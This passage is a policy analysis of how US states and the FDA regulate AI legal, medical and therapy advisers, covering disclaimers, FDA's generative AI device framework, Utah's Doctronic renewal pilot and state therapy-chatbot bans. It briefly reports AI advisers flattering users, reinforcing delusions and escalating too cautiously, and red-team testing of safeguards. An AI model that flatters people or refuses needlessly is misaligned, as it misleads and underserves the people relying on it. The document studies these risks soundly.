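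Colorado's drafters began with a formal exemption but found it hard to leave room for innovation while protecting consumers. Utah's working group nevertheless proposes an exemption for technology-based legal services, including AI, if users receive conspicuous notices that the tool is not an attorney, doesn't provide the same service as one, can make mistakes and is no substitute for a licensed lawyer's advice. The notices would also have to state that what users tell the tool is not privileged, so an opponent might obtain it and use it in court.

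The draft leaves open whether Utah should also require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does but Texas does not. The working group had the draft on its agenda for 2 September 2026. It wanted enforcement staff at the Utah State Bar to review the proposed rule before public comment.

### New York's S7263

The earlier wording of New York Senate bill S7263, which also appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred deployers from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that the law reserves to lawyers and many other licensed professionals. Users could have sued for their losses, and telling them they were talking to a chatbot would not by itself have protected the deployer.

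A technology committee of the New York State Bar Association backed that approach in January 2026, in the association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026). Critics objected that it covered far more than chatbots that impersonate professionals, as Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) explains. Sateesh Nori, who works in legal services in New York, told Utah's working group in May that his organisation might have to close two tools, one that helps tenants with poor housing conditions and one that helps them recover deposits. Virginia legislators had already shelved a similar bill, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026).

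On 26 May 2026 the Senate replaced the ban with a much narrower one. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would prohibit a deployer from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Users would no longer have a right to sue under the bill. Instead, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A deployer would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, and the bill does not cover developers that only license their technology to a deployer.

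As amended, S7263 is close to title protection. A tool that told a tenant exactly how to answer her landlord, without posing as a lawyer, would probably comply with it, though the tool might still break New York's existing law on unlicensed practice. The Utah draft was written three months after the amendment, but it describes New York as considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots, which fits only the earlier wording.

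The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records no vote to pass it. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends at the close of 2026, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. New York enacted another chatbot law in October, but that law concerns companion features for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

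The amended bill would still require a conspicuous notice that the user is talking to AI, but the notice would not excuse a deployer whose chatbot posed as a lawyer. In Texas, a notice of similar length is enough to exempt a deployer from the rules on unlicensed practice of law.

### What a disclaimer does for the user

Suppose a tenant asks an AI adviser how long he has to answer an eviction claim. It tells him ten days, but he has only five, so he misses the deadline and loses his home. The bottom of the screen displayed a notice throughout the conversation that the tool was no substitute for an attorney.

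Under a rule like the Texas one, the disclaimer protects the deployer from prosecution for unlicensed practice, but it does much less for the tenant. He knew that the tool could make mistakes, but the same line appeared under its correct answers, so it gave him no reason to doubt this one. It also directed him to a lawyer, whom he probably couldn't afford. If the tool tends to give users the answers they want, he had even less reason to check, because he was hoping to hear ten days.

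Utah's proposed notice about privilege is more useful because a user can act on it. After reading it, a tenant who has secretly sublet a room might decide not to mention the sublet. However, the notice would present as settled a question on which American courts still disagree. The Utah Supreme Court draft cites a 2026 New York ruling that conversations with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged because Claude is not an attorney. It also cites a Michigan ruling from the same year that treated ChatGPT as a tool and protected a litigant's use of it as part of her own case preparation.

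After the eviction, the tenant's main remedy is to sue. State law now lets people sue over harm from unlicensed practice. Under the Utah proposal, they would presumably lose that right if the service no longer counted as unlicensed practice, though they would keep their other remedies. The tenant would then have to prove something else, such as negligence, and the deployer would point to the warning on the screen. The working group itself doubts that people who represent themselves could afford such a case. Courts have so far heard few challenges to AI legal advice as unlicensed practice, including an insurer's suit, Nippon Life v. OpenAI.

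Many deployers also ask users to waive their right to claim for losses, often alongside the disclaimer. The disclaimer tells the tenant that the adviser is not a lawyer, while the waiver makes him bear the losses from the adviser's mistakes. Lucian Pera, an expert on legal ethics who spoke to the Utah group, said that the broad waivers in many AI tools may conflict with state consumer law. North Carolina forbids such waivers for document software, and Bednarz and colleagues would forbid them for AI tools. The Texas statute and Utah's draft exclusion contain no such ban.

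The best argument for relying on disclaimers is that the tenant's realistic alternatives were a general-purpose chatbot or no help at all, and the old rules didn't protect him from either. Requiring only a disclaimer might let a housing charity offer him something better without paying for a compliance lawyer. This is a good reason to lift the threat of prosecution, but a weak reason to require nothing else, because a company that built its adviser over a weekend can display the same disclaimer as a charity that spent six months testing one.

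States could help the tenant more by banning waivers and requiring insurance. A ban on waivers would cost a careful deployer little. Compulsory insurance would cost more, but it would give the tenant a better chance of being paid, and an insurer would have good reason to ask how often the tool gets deadlines wrong. Colorado doesn't require insurance for AI tools, although some of the regulators Bednarz and colleagues consulted wanted such a requirement. Even for lawyers, only Oregon and Idaho require insurance.

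Colorado's duty to warn users who may lose a legal right is more promising than a general disclaimer, if deployers give the warning at the right moment. When the tenant asked about his deadline, the adviser could have told him to confirm the date with the court clerk that day, which he could have done without a lawyer.

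## What must a deployer do before offering AI medical advice?

In the United States, two sets of rules can apply to AI medical advice. Federal law treats some health software as a medical device, and the company behind it may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. State law reserves the practice of medicine for licensed people. Neither set of rules applies to an app that explains what cholesterol is, but an app that renews a patient's prescription for cholesterol pills may have to satisfy both.

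### When software counts as a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intention largely from what the company claims about the product. If two apps use the same model and give the same answer about a photograph of a mole, the one advertised as a skin cancer check is a device, but the one offered as a general assistant probably isn't. Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

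The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices need no review before sale, although their makers generally have to register with the agency. Most Class II devices need clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices need approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. If a device is new in kind but not high-risk, the maker can use a separate route called De Novo. Clearance and approval are both forms of licensing, but they license a product for a stated use rather than a practitioner.

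A deployer that builds a medical adviser on another company's model normally has to submit its own application to the FDA. The FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

Hardly any generative AI has been through this process. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to an apparent exception, a voice agent from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The agent talks to patients, but a fixed protocol controls the clinical side, which may be why the department doesn't count it.

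### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports health professionals from medical device rules, on condition that they can review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA had interpreted the exemption as not covering software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of several options. In January 2026 it said it would generally not enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate. Its revised guidance on wellness products also let more wearables estimate measures such as blood pressure without FDA review, if the maker doesn't offer them for diagnosing or managing disease.

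The change on decision support does not directly help AI advisers that patients use, because the exemption covers only tools for professionals. The wellness guidance may matter more, because companies benefit from describing their products modestly. Two products from the glucose sensor company Dexcom show how much the description matters. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors to give users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no submission to the FDA. Its newer Glucose Health Program also offers tailored guidance, but Dexcom intends it to help screen for diabetes and possibly lower blood sugar in people with prediabetes. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) lists that programme among devices that would ordinarily need authorisation.

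Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the rules for AI software that counts as a medical device haven't changed. She described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many of their makers are waiting to learn what evidence the FDA will want.

### How independent, and how serious?

The FDA's fullest answer so far is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. The paper isn't even draft guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The paper addresses the difficulty of testing generative AI. Companies have usually tested medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but with generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical",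 the agency wrote (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by both how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. At the lowest level of independence, the function gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. At the next level, it tells the user what to do. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the top level it acts alone. The consequences are rated from limited to severe.

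Innolitics reproduces some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the system only gives advice. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

This treats advice more seriously than the Texas exemption for legal software does. The FDA considers an instruction no less directive when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency also recognises that informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and that tools for patients may carry more risk than tools for professionals. A man might first ask what causes heartburn,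 and ten messages later the tool might tell him to take an antacid and go to bed. The FDA would judge the tool on realistic conversations like this one, not on the first reply.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering harm from too much escalation as well as too little, including unnecessary care, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust. Sending everyone to hospital therefore wouldn't be a safe way to pass.

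A company could place its adviser precisely on both axes of the grid and still not know whether it needed to apply. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't yet explained which generative AI functions are devices, how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

### Examining software as if it were a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" review of generative AI devices that borrows from how doctors are trained and licensed. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so they examine her on a sample of problems and watch her work under supervision before letting her practise.

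A company would begin with benchmarking, which means running many test cases through the device in the form in which it will be sold. The agency lists ten areas to test, and the company would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. Some cover material found in a medical exam, such as drug interactions, dose calculations and asking the right follow-up questions. Others cover behaviour, where the device should recognise an emergency as a conversation develops, avoid reassuring the user too much, admit uncertainty and stay within its role when a user tries to manipulate it. Testers would also repeat and rephrase questions, and check performance across dialects and levels of literacy.

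The flattering adviser in the warfarin example could pass the knowledge tests but fail the reassurance test, though the example doesn't show how reliably such tests detect flattery.

After benchmarking comes what the agency calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, and riskier devices would face more demanding ones:

- The company runs the device on records of past patients.
- The device works silently alongside real care, and clinicians don't see its output.
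- Trained actors play patients.
- Independent clinicians judge the device's output in real cases.
- The company runs a prospective study, perhaps a randomised trial.

Testing methods that rely on past or hidden data don't suit chatbots well. Giese (2026) explains in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that a patient's next message depends on the device's last reply, so a company can't test a new model just by replaying an old conversation. Deployers would therefore probably need to test with actors or volunteers, which costs more and must be repeated after a major update.

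Many medical questions also have no single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A median clinician is sometimes wrong, so a device that matched one would meet the second standard while regularly disagreeing with the panel.

### The objections

The FDA received hundreds of comments by its October deadline, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Business groups mostly worry about how widely the scheme would apply. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the agency to refine them and not to apply them to software that isn't legally a device. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and foundation model developers, who would benefit from a narrow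 boundary. Patient advocates want a wider boundary. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not their owners market them for health.

The most important disagreement is about how much evidence a company needs before launch and how much it can gather afterwards. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch if the company monitors the device closely afterwards. The company might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of people and may bankrupt a start-up before it earns anything,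 while monitoring covers later versions and the patients who actually use the device.

Innolitics is right, despite its commercial interest, that a study of one version soon goes out of date. But monitoring finds a fault only after patients have received the bad advice, and only if someone recognises it. If an AI adviser tells a woman that her chest pain is a strained muscle and she dies at home, her family may never connect her death to the advice. For advice at the severe end of the FDA's scale, later monitoring is a poor substitute for a test with actors.

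The FDA may not accept less evidence before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency has long said that data collected after launch could fill gaps in a device's evidence, but in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. Her more basic criticism is that the agency hasn't explained how a company should define what a generative device is supposed to do, which has to be settled before anyone can set a pass mark.

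The deployer doesn't control the underlying model. The FDA suggests a confidential file in which the model's developer could describe it, including its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to announce updates. A deployer could refer to the file in its own application if the developer agreed. But the scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

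### What the FDA's pilot allows before authorisation

In January 2026 the FDA began accepting applications for TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot that offers a version of this trade. It is effectively a sandbox in which a participating company can offer its device before the FDA has authorised it for the use in question. The agency may also agree not to enforce rules on informed consent and ethics boards.

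The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* restricts the pilot to American manufacturers and to devices that support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision. The device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and it must treat a listed chronic condition, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, long-term pain, depression or anxiety. Companies can use the waiver only within ACCESS, a payment scheme run by Medicare, the federal insurer that mainly covers older people. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. Those companies must collect data on how patients fare, and the agency expects them to apply eventually for ordinary authorisation.

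Giese reports that the pilot had four participants by 1 September 2026. Unpacked, from the company Limbic, is the closest of the four to an AI adviser. It treats depression through twenty-minute telephone calls with an AI voice agent. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. The company excludes patients who have suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail patients over 80.

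Limbic has published more evidence than the other participants. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a general-purpose language model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. The model with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist competence, against 3.2 for the model alone, and also outscored the human therapists. The researchers tried four underlying models and found smaller differences between them when they ran inside Limbic's software, which is encouraging for a deployer that may have to change models.

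However, the clinicians rated how good a single session looked, not whether anybody recovered, and the volunteers had said they weren't at risk of harming themselves. Some of Limbic's components also scored much lower, including the one that detects messages about suicide or abuse, which had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of risky messages the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss nearly a third of the risky messages. Excluding suicidal patients at the start reduces the danger, but someone with depression can become suicidal during treatment, so the human supervision has to be effective.

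The FDA asks applicants to the pilot for evidence of adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit, but says it hasn't yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Giese therefore goes too far in taking Limbic's selection to mean that the agency found enough clinical evidence to put the device on the market. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* adds that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence applicants need to be selected. A rival to Limbic that wasn't selected would have a fair complaint about unequal treatment, and FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the agency may legally let some devices on to the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar ones outside the pilot.

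### Utah's permission to renew prescriptions

Utah allows one company, Doctronic, to run an AI system that renews prescriptions under an agreement with the state's AI office. A patient running out of blood pressure pills can answer the system's questions and get another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

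Doctronic's pilot is formally a sandbox, but it resembles a conditional licence, with a list of about 190 permitted drugs and a period of supervised practice. Physicians review less as the pilot moves through its three phases. In Phase 1, a licensed practitioner must authorise every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Doctronic sends the state monthly reports, and the AI office can require changes if it sees new risks.

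After about three months, the office had received two reports and heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

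In April 2026, Utah's medical board called for the pilot to be suspended. One of the critics' main complaints was that the system can work from a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, without the patient's full medical record. The dispensing record won't show that a patient's kidneys are failing or that she is pregnant.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied in a memorandum on 6 May that ordinary care often falls short of the critics' standard too. Covering doctors approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and in most states a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement for records would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or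 take a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they refused.

The office acknowledged a weakness in its comparison. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while old test results matter most in long-term illness. One reason the office gave for not requiring full records was that a physician reviews every renewal in Phase 1. That is a good reason during Phase 1, but the state should reconsider whether to require full records before physicians stop reviewing each request.

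The memorandum also shows that licence conditions are hard to write in advance. Doctronic's list supposedly excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and clinical experts had removed several riskier ones before launch. Yet the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. Patients on blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the request to a physician.

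The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Otherwise, a patient who suffered a stroke after a bad renewal would have had to fight those terms in court. A regulator could have read the terms on the company's website before launch.

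Over the first five months, the reviewing physicians judged 31% of the system's escalations overly cautious. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with about 65 renewal recommendations per 1,000 requests. Some of those disagreements may have been trivial, but in a later phase the patient could receive the drug before any physician reviewed the recommendation.

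The data came from the company's own physicians, who were assessing their employer's product and may have been inclined to accept a recommendation they had already seen. A stronger check would have outside physicians decide a random sample of requests without seeing the system's answer. Utah's expansion of the pilot in October 2026 makes such a check more valuable, because the agreement rate will be harder to measure once physicians stop reviewing every case.

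### Licensing AI as a medical practitioner

Some doctors and policy researchers want to replace this patchwork with a licence for the AI system itself. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three such proposals: Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. The agency says two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The proposals would instead use licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

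Licensing an AI adviser like a practitioner is attractive because a practitioner's licence covers a range of work. A device maker seeks permission for a stated use, but patients ask an adviser about whatever is bothering them. A licence could set a scope, such as renewing stable prescriptions or treating minor infections, and widen it as the adviser's record improved. Doctronic's phases already work roughly like this. Re-examining a model would also be easier than re-examining a person, since it can be tested on thousands of cases in a day whenever its developer changes it.

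A high exam score is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a doctor. A medical board can assume that a candidate who diagnoses pneumonia correctly will also notice if the patient says he is eight years old, because it has long experience of how human abilities go together. It has much less experience of how a model's abilities go together, so supervised practice ought to count for more when assessing an AI system.

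The risk of losing her licence and career may also be part of why a doctor practises carefully. Suspending a model doesn't deter it, so the deterrent has to apply to the deployer, which would need to hold the licence, carry the insurance and answer complaints. Otherwise, a company could treat the system as the responsible practitioner and itself as only a supplier.

It is also unclear who would issue the licence. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates products and has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Under a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, an AI system could count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs only if both the state authorised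 it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's agreement provides only the state authorisation.

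## Why have some states banned AI therapy instead of licensing it?

The states that ban AI therapy have mostly extended their existing rule that only licensed professionals may treat mental illness. A legislature can do that in a few pages. To license a therapy chatbot, a state would need a test that separates safe chatbots from dangerous ones, and no American regulator has settled on such a test.

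### Counting the laws

Published counts of these laws differ because they count different things. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide on an app maker's website, counts six laws. The guide includes Utah, which permits therapy chatbots, but omits Colorado and Maine because it covers only statutes its author could read on an official site. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) lists a different six, and MultiState adds Idaho.

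Together, these lists include nine states with a law aimed at AI in mental health care. The table groups seven of those states by what their laws restrict.

| What the law restricts | States | Can a company sell a chatbot that treats anxiety? |
|---|---|---|
| Providing therapy | Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont | Only if a mental health professional provides the therapy |
| Programming AI to do a therapist's work, or claiming that it is a therapist | Nevada | Not if the company programmed it specifically for that work |
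| Claiming that AI is a mental health professional | Idaho, Tennessee | Yes, if the company doesn't present it as one |
| Disclosure and the use of personal data | Utah | Yes, if it discloses that it is AI and the company doesn't sell users' health information |

Colorado and Maine are harder to classify. Ruder calls both laws bans, but uses the same word for Tennessee's law, which is a single sentence prohibiting anyone from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The number of outright bans is therefore three on the narrowest count, four with Nevada, and possibly as many as six.

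Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, according to Moen. Nevada's law has the highest stated fine, up to $15,000 per violation, and bans schools from using AI as a counsellor or psychologist.

A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found common rules on disclosing that the user is talking to AI, protecting children, responding to a crisis and not posing as a licensed service. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

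### What Vermont's ban covers

Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) prohibits any "corporation or entity" from offering mental health services to the public, with or without AI, unless a mental health professional provides them. The deployer is therefore the main target. A company that only supplies the underlying model probably isn't offering a service to the public. Both the attorney general and users can sue a deployer under the state's consumer protection law. Professionals who misuse AI face discipline from their own regulators.

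The law defines mental health services as diagnosing, treating or addressing someone's mental health through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic communication is one intended to diagnose or treat a problem, support recovery or give clinical advice. Reassurance or empathy can also count if the deployer offers it as clinical support. A therapeutic decision is the final choice of a diagnosis or treatment.

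The definition joins its two parts with "and", so a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that comforts people but never chooses a treatment. A court might decide that suggesting a week of breathing exercises to a man with panic attacks counts as choosing a treatment.

The deployer's intention matters even more. Suppose a widow says she can't see the point of getting up, and two chatbots send her the same kind reply, asking about her sleep. The chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is probably illegal in Vermont, but the one sold as a friend probably isn't, because its deployer never intended it to treat anyone. A deployer can also still sell a meditation course or a mood diary. Earlier drafts expressly exempted general self-help resources, but the final text doesn't, so a company that sells an interactive self-help programme has less certainty than it would in Illinois.

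Vermont doesn't require every human therapist to have a licence. Its definition of a mental health professional includes unlicensed psychotherapists who are on a state roster. A person can therefore enter the occupation through something like registration, but a chatbot can't enter on its own, however well it performs.

The ban allows some supervised uses of AI. A professional may use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if she reviews and approves the services, and she may prescribe or recommend software that the FDA has authorised. Companies can also offer AI therapy within a study that an ethics or privacy board has approved. This exception is valuable because blocking research would make it harder to find out whether the ban was still necessary.

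### What evidence would a licence require?

The FDA put a version of this question to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 6 November 2025. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient with major depression who has become tearful under stress. He has refused every suggestion of therapy but is willing to try software. His doctor prescribes a large-language-model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a therapist. The patient uses it alone at home.

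The members saw benefits, including shorter waits and earlier notice that a patient needs more help. They also worried that the chatbot might miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or change after an update. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they wanted several kinds of evidence before such a product went on sale.

Trials would need a stronger comparison than patients on a waiting list, who receive nothing, because almost any attention can look effective by comparison. They would also need to exclude fewer patients, since many people with depression have other conditions. The members wanted researchers to use more than the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. They also asked whether patients could manage daily life better and how often the device missed a safety problem. Testing would start under clinicians' supervision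 and proceed in steps.

The FDA then described three more independent versions of the imaginary product. The first would be sold without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, the second would diagnose and treat depression by itself, and the third would extend to several conditions related to sadness. The members considered all three much riskier. They would consider the first only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis. For the second, they said current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts. They were even more reluctant about children and adolescents.

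That judgment was about the AI of 2025, and models have improved quickly since. But the committee's list would be hard for any model to satisfy, because it includes what happens to patients over months, which exam scores can't show. The committee also set no pass mark. It wanted to know how often a device missed a safety problem but didn't say how often would be too often, so a licensing authority would have to choose a limit.

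At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind. The health department's more recent count still includes no generative AI, and Limbic's depression treatment is in the FDA's pilot but has not been authorised. Vermont's exception for authorised software therefore does not yet cover any generative AI therapist.

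### Germany's provisional listing

Germany takes a middle course between a ban and requiring full proof before launch. Under a law passed in 2019, doctors can prescribe health apps from an official directory, and the public health insurers pay for them. An app must be a lawful medical device and meet standards for safety and data protection. If its maker can't yet prove that it helps patients, the federal medicines and devices institute can list it provisionally, normally for a year, during which the maker must collect the missing evidence. The institute then lists the app permanently, extends the trial period or removes it.

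The deadline is the best feature of this arrangement, because a company earns money while it runs its study but can't remain "promising" indefinitely. The drawback is that patients may spend months on an app that turns out not to work when they could have had something better.

An American state couldn't copy provisional listing unchanged for AI therapists, because it assumes that the regulator already knows the app is reasonably safe and only needs to learn how much it helps. That is a fair assumption for a structured course of exercises on insomnia, but safety is the main uncertainty with a chatbot that composes a new reply to each suicidal user. A provisional permission would have to start with clinicians watching the conversations, as the FDA committee suggested.

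### California's audits for children's chatbots

California's legislature passed its own ban, SB 903, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). When he vetoed a bill on children's chatbots in 2025, he wrote that he wanted protections that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" (California Legislature, *AB 1064*).

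Three weeks before the 2026 veto, Newsom signed a law that lets children use companion chatbots under certain conditions (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. An operator that admits children must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from talking to a suitable adult, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or giving excessive praise or flattery. The law therefore treats a form of sycophancy as a safety problem. The chatbot also may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless its maker designed it to do so and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

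An outside auditor must then check whether the operator has policies that meet these duties and follows them. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for a chatbot released later. The operator must commission another every two years, and also before any major change that its own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. The auditor's report must document how the operator tested its safeguards, which makes it more informative than the management certificate described earlier. The state attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while parents see only a short version on the operator's website.

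The law requires a check before launch but not a licence. No official has to approve the chatbot, and it doesn't have to reach a set score. Penalties come later and can reach $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) points out that harmed children and their parents can also sue, which none of the other new laws it reviewed allows.

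Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption spares small companies a large bill, but a start-up whose only product is an AI companion for lonely teenagers could go unaudited for years. Such a company may need an outside audit more than a large developer with its own safety staff.

### The case for a ban

People looking for therapy often find it hard to judge its quality. A man with severe depression may blame himself when a treatment fails, and someone losing touch with reality may prefer an adviser that agrees with him. At the FDA meeting, the researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and respond unsafely to prompts about suicide. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, warned that users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, so a company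 can't keep its product safe just by labelling it for mild cases.

A licence granted too early could make this worse. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that a company might use the FDA's authorisation as a defence when an injured user sought redress. Users may also trust a chatbot more because it is licensed, and that trust would be misplaced if examiners had no sound way to test the chatbot. Until examiners have one, refusing a licence is more honest than issuing one that certifies very little.

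### The case against

People still want therapy after a state bans AI therapy. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, promotes the vetoed bill but also reports that nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. If a company withdraws its therapy chatbot from such an area, some users will probably turn to a companion or general-purpose chatbot. Those products may have no clinicians involved and no clinical trials, and the ban mostly doesn't cover them because their owners don't claim to treat anyone.

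General-purpose chatbots are a familiar alternative that is easy to reach. People were using them for emotional support before any of these bans, so that use isn't evidence that the bans caused a switch. The bans also strengthen the incentive, which the FDA's rules already create, to make modest claims about a product. Slingshot AI's app Ash helps users with stress and relationships, and the company's psychologist urged the FDA committee to affirm that such wellness products can remain low-risk. He may be right about many users, but a person in serious distress can open a wellness app as easily as a medical one.

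Companion laws can close part of this gap. Rhode Island has both a therapy ban and a companion law, so from 2027 a user who leaves a therapy product for a companion product should at least find a crisis protocol. Illinois, Nevada and Vermont are not among the twelve states that Tobey and colleagues list as having companion laws. Large companies may apply California's rules nationwide for convenience, but a user in Illinois can't count on a small company doing so.

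Enforcement is another weakness. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) found it unclear which of four licensing boards would handle a chatbot that offered restricted services without naming a profession. The board had received only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year, and the three it described all concerned human therapists, including one who used AI to guide a session. Licensing boards are used to investigating people they have licensed, which doesn't include a chatbot's owner. A user who has come to think of the chatbot as a friend is also unlikely to report it.

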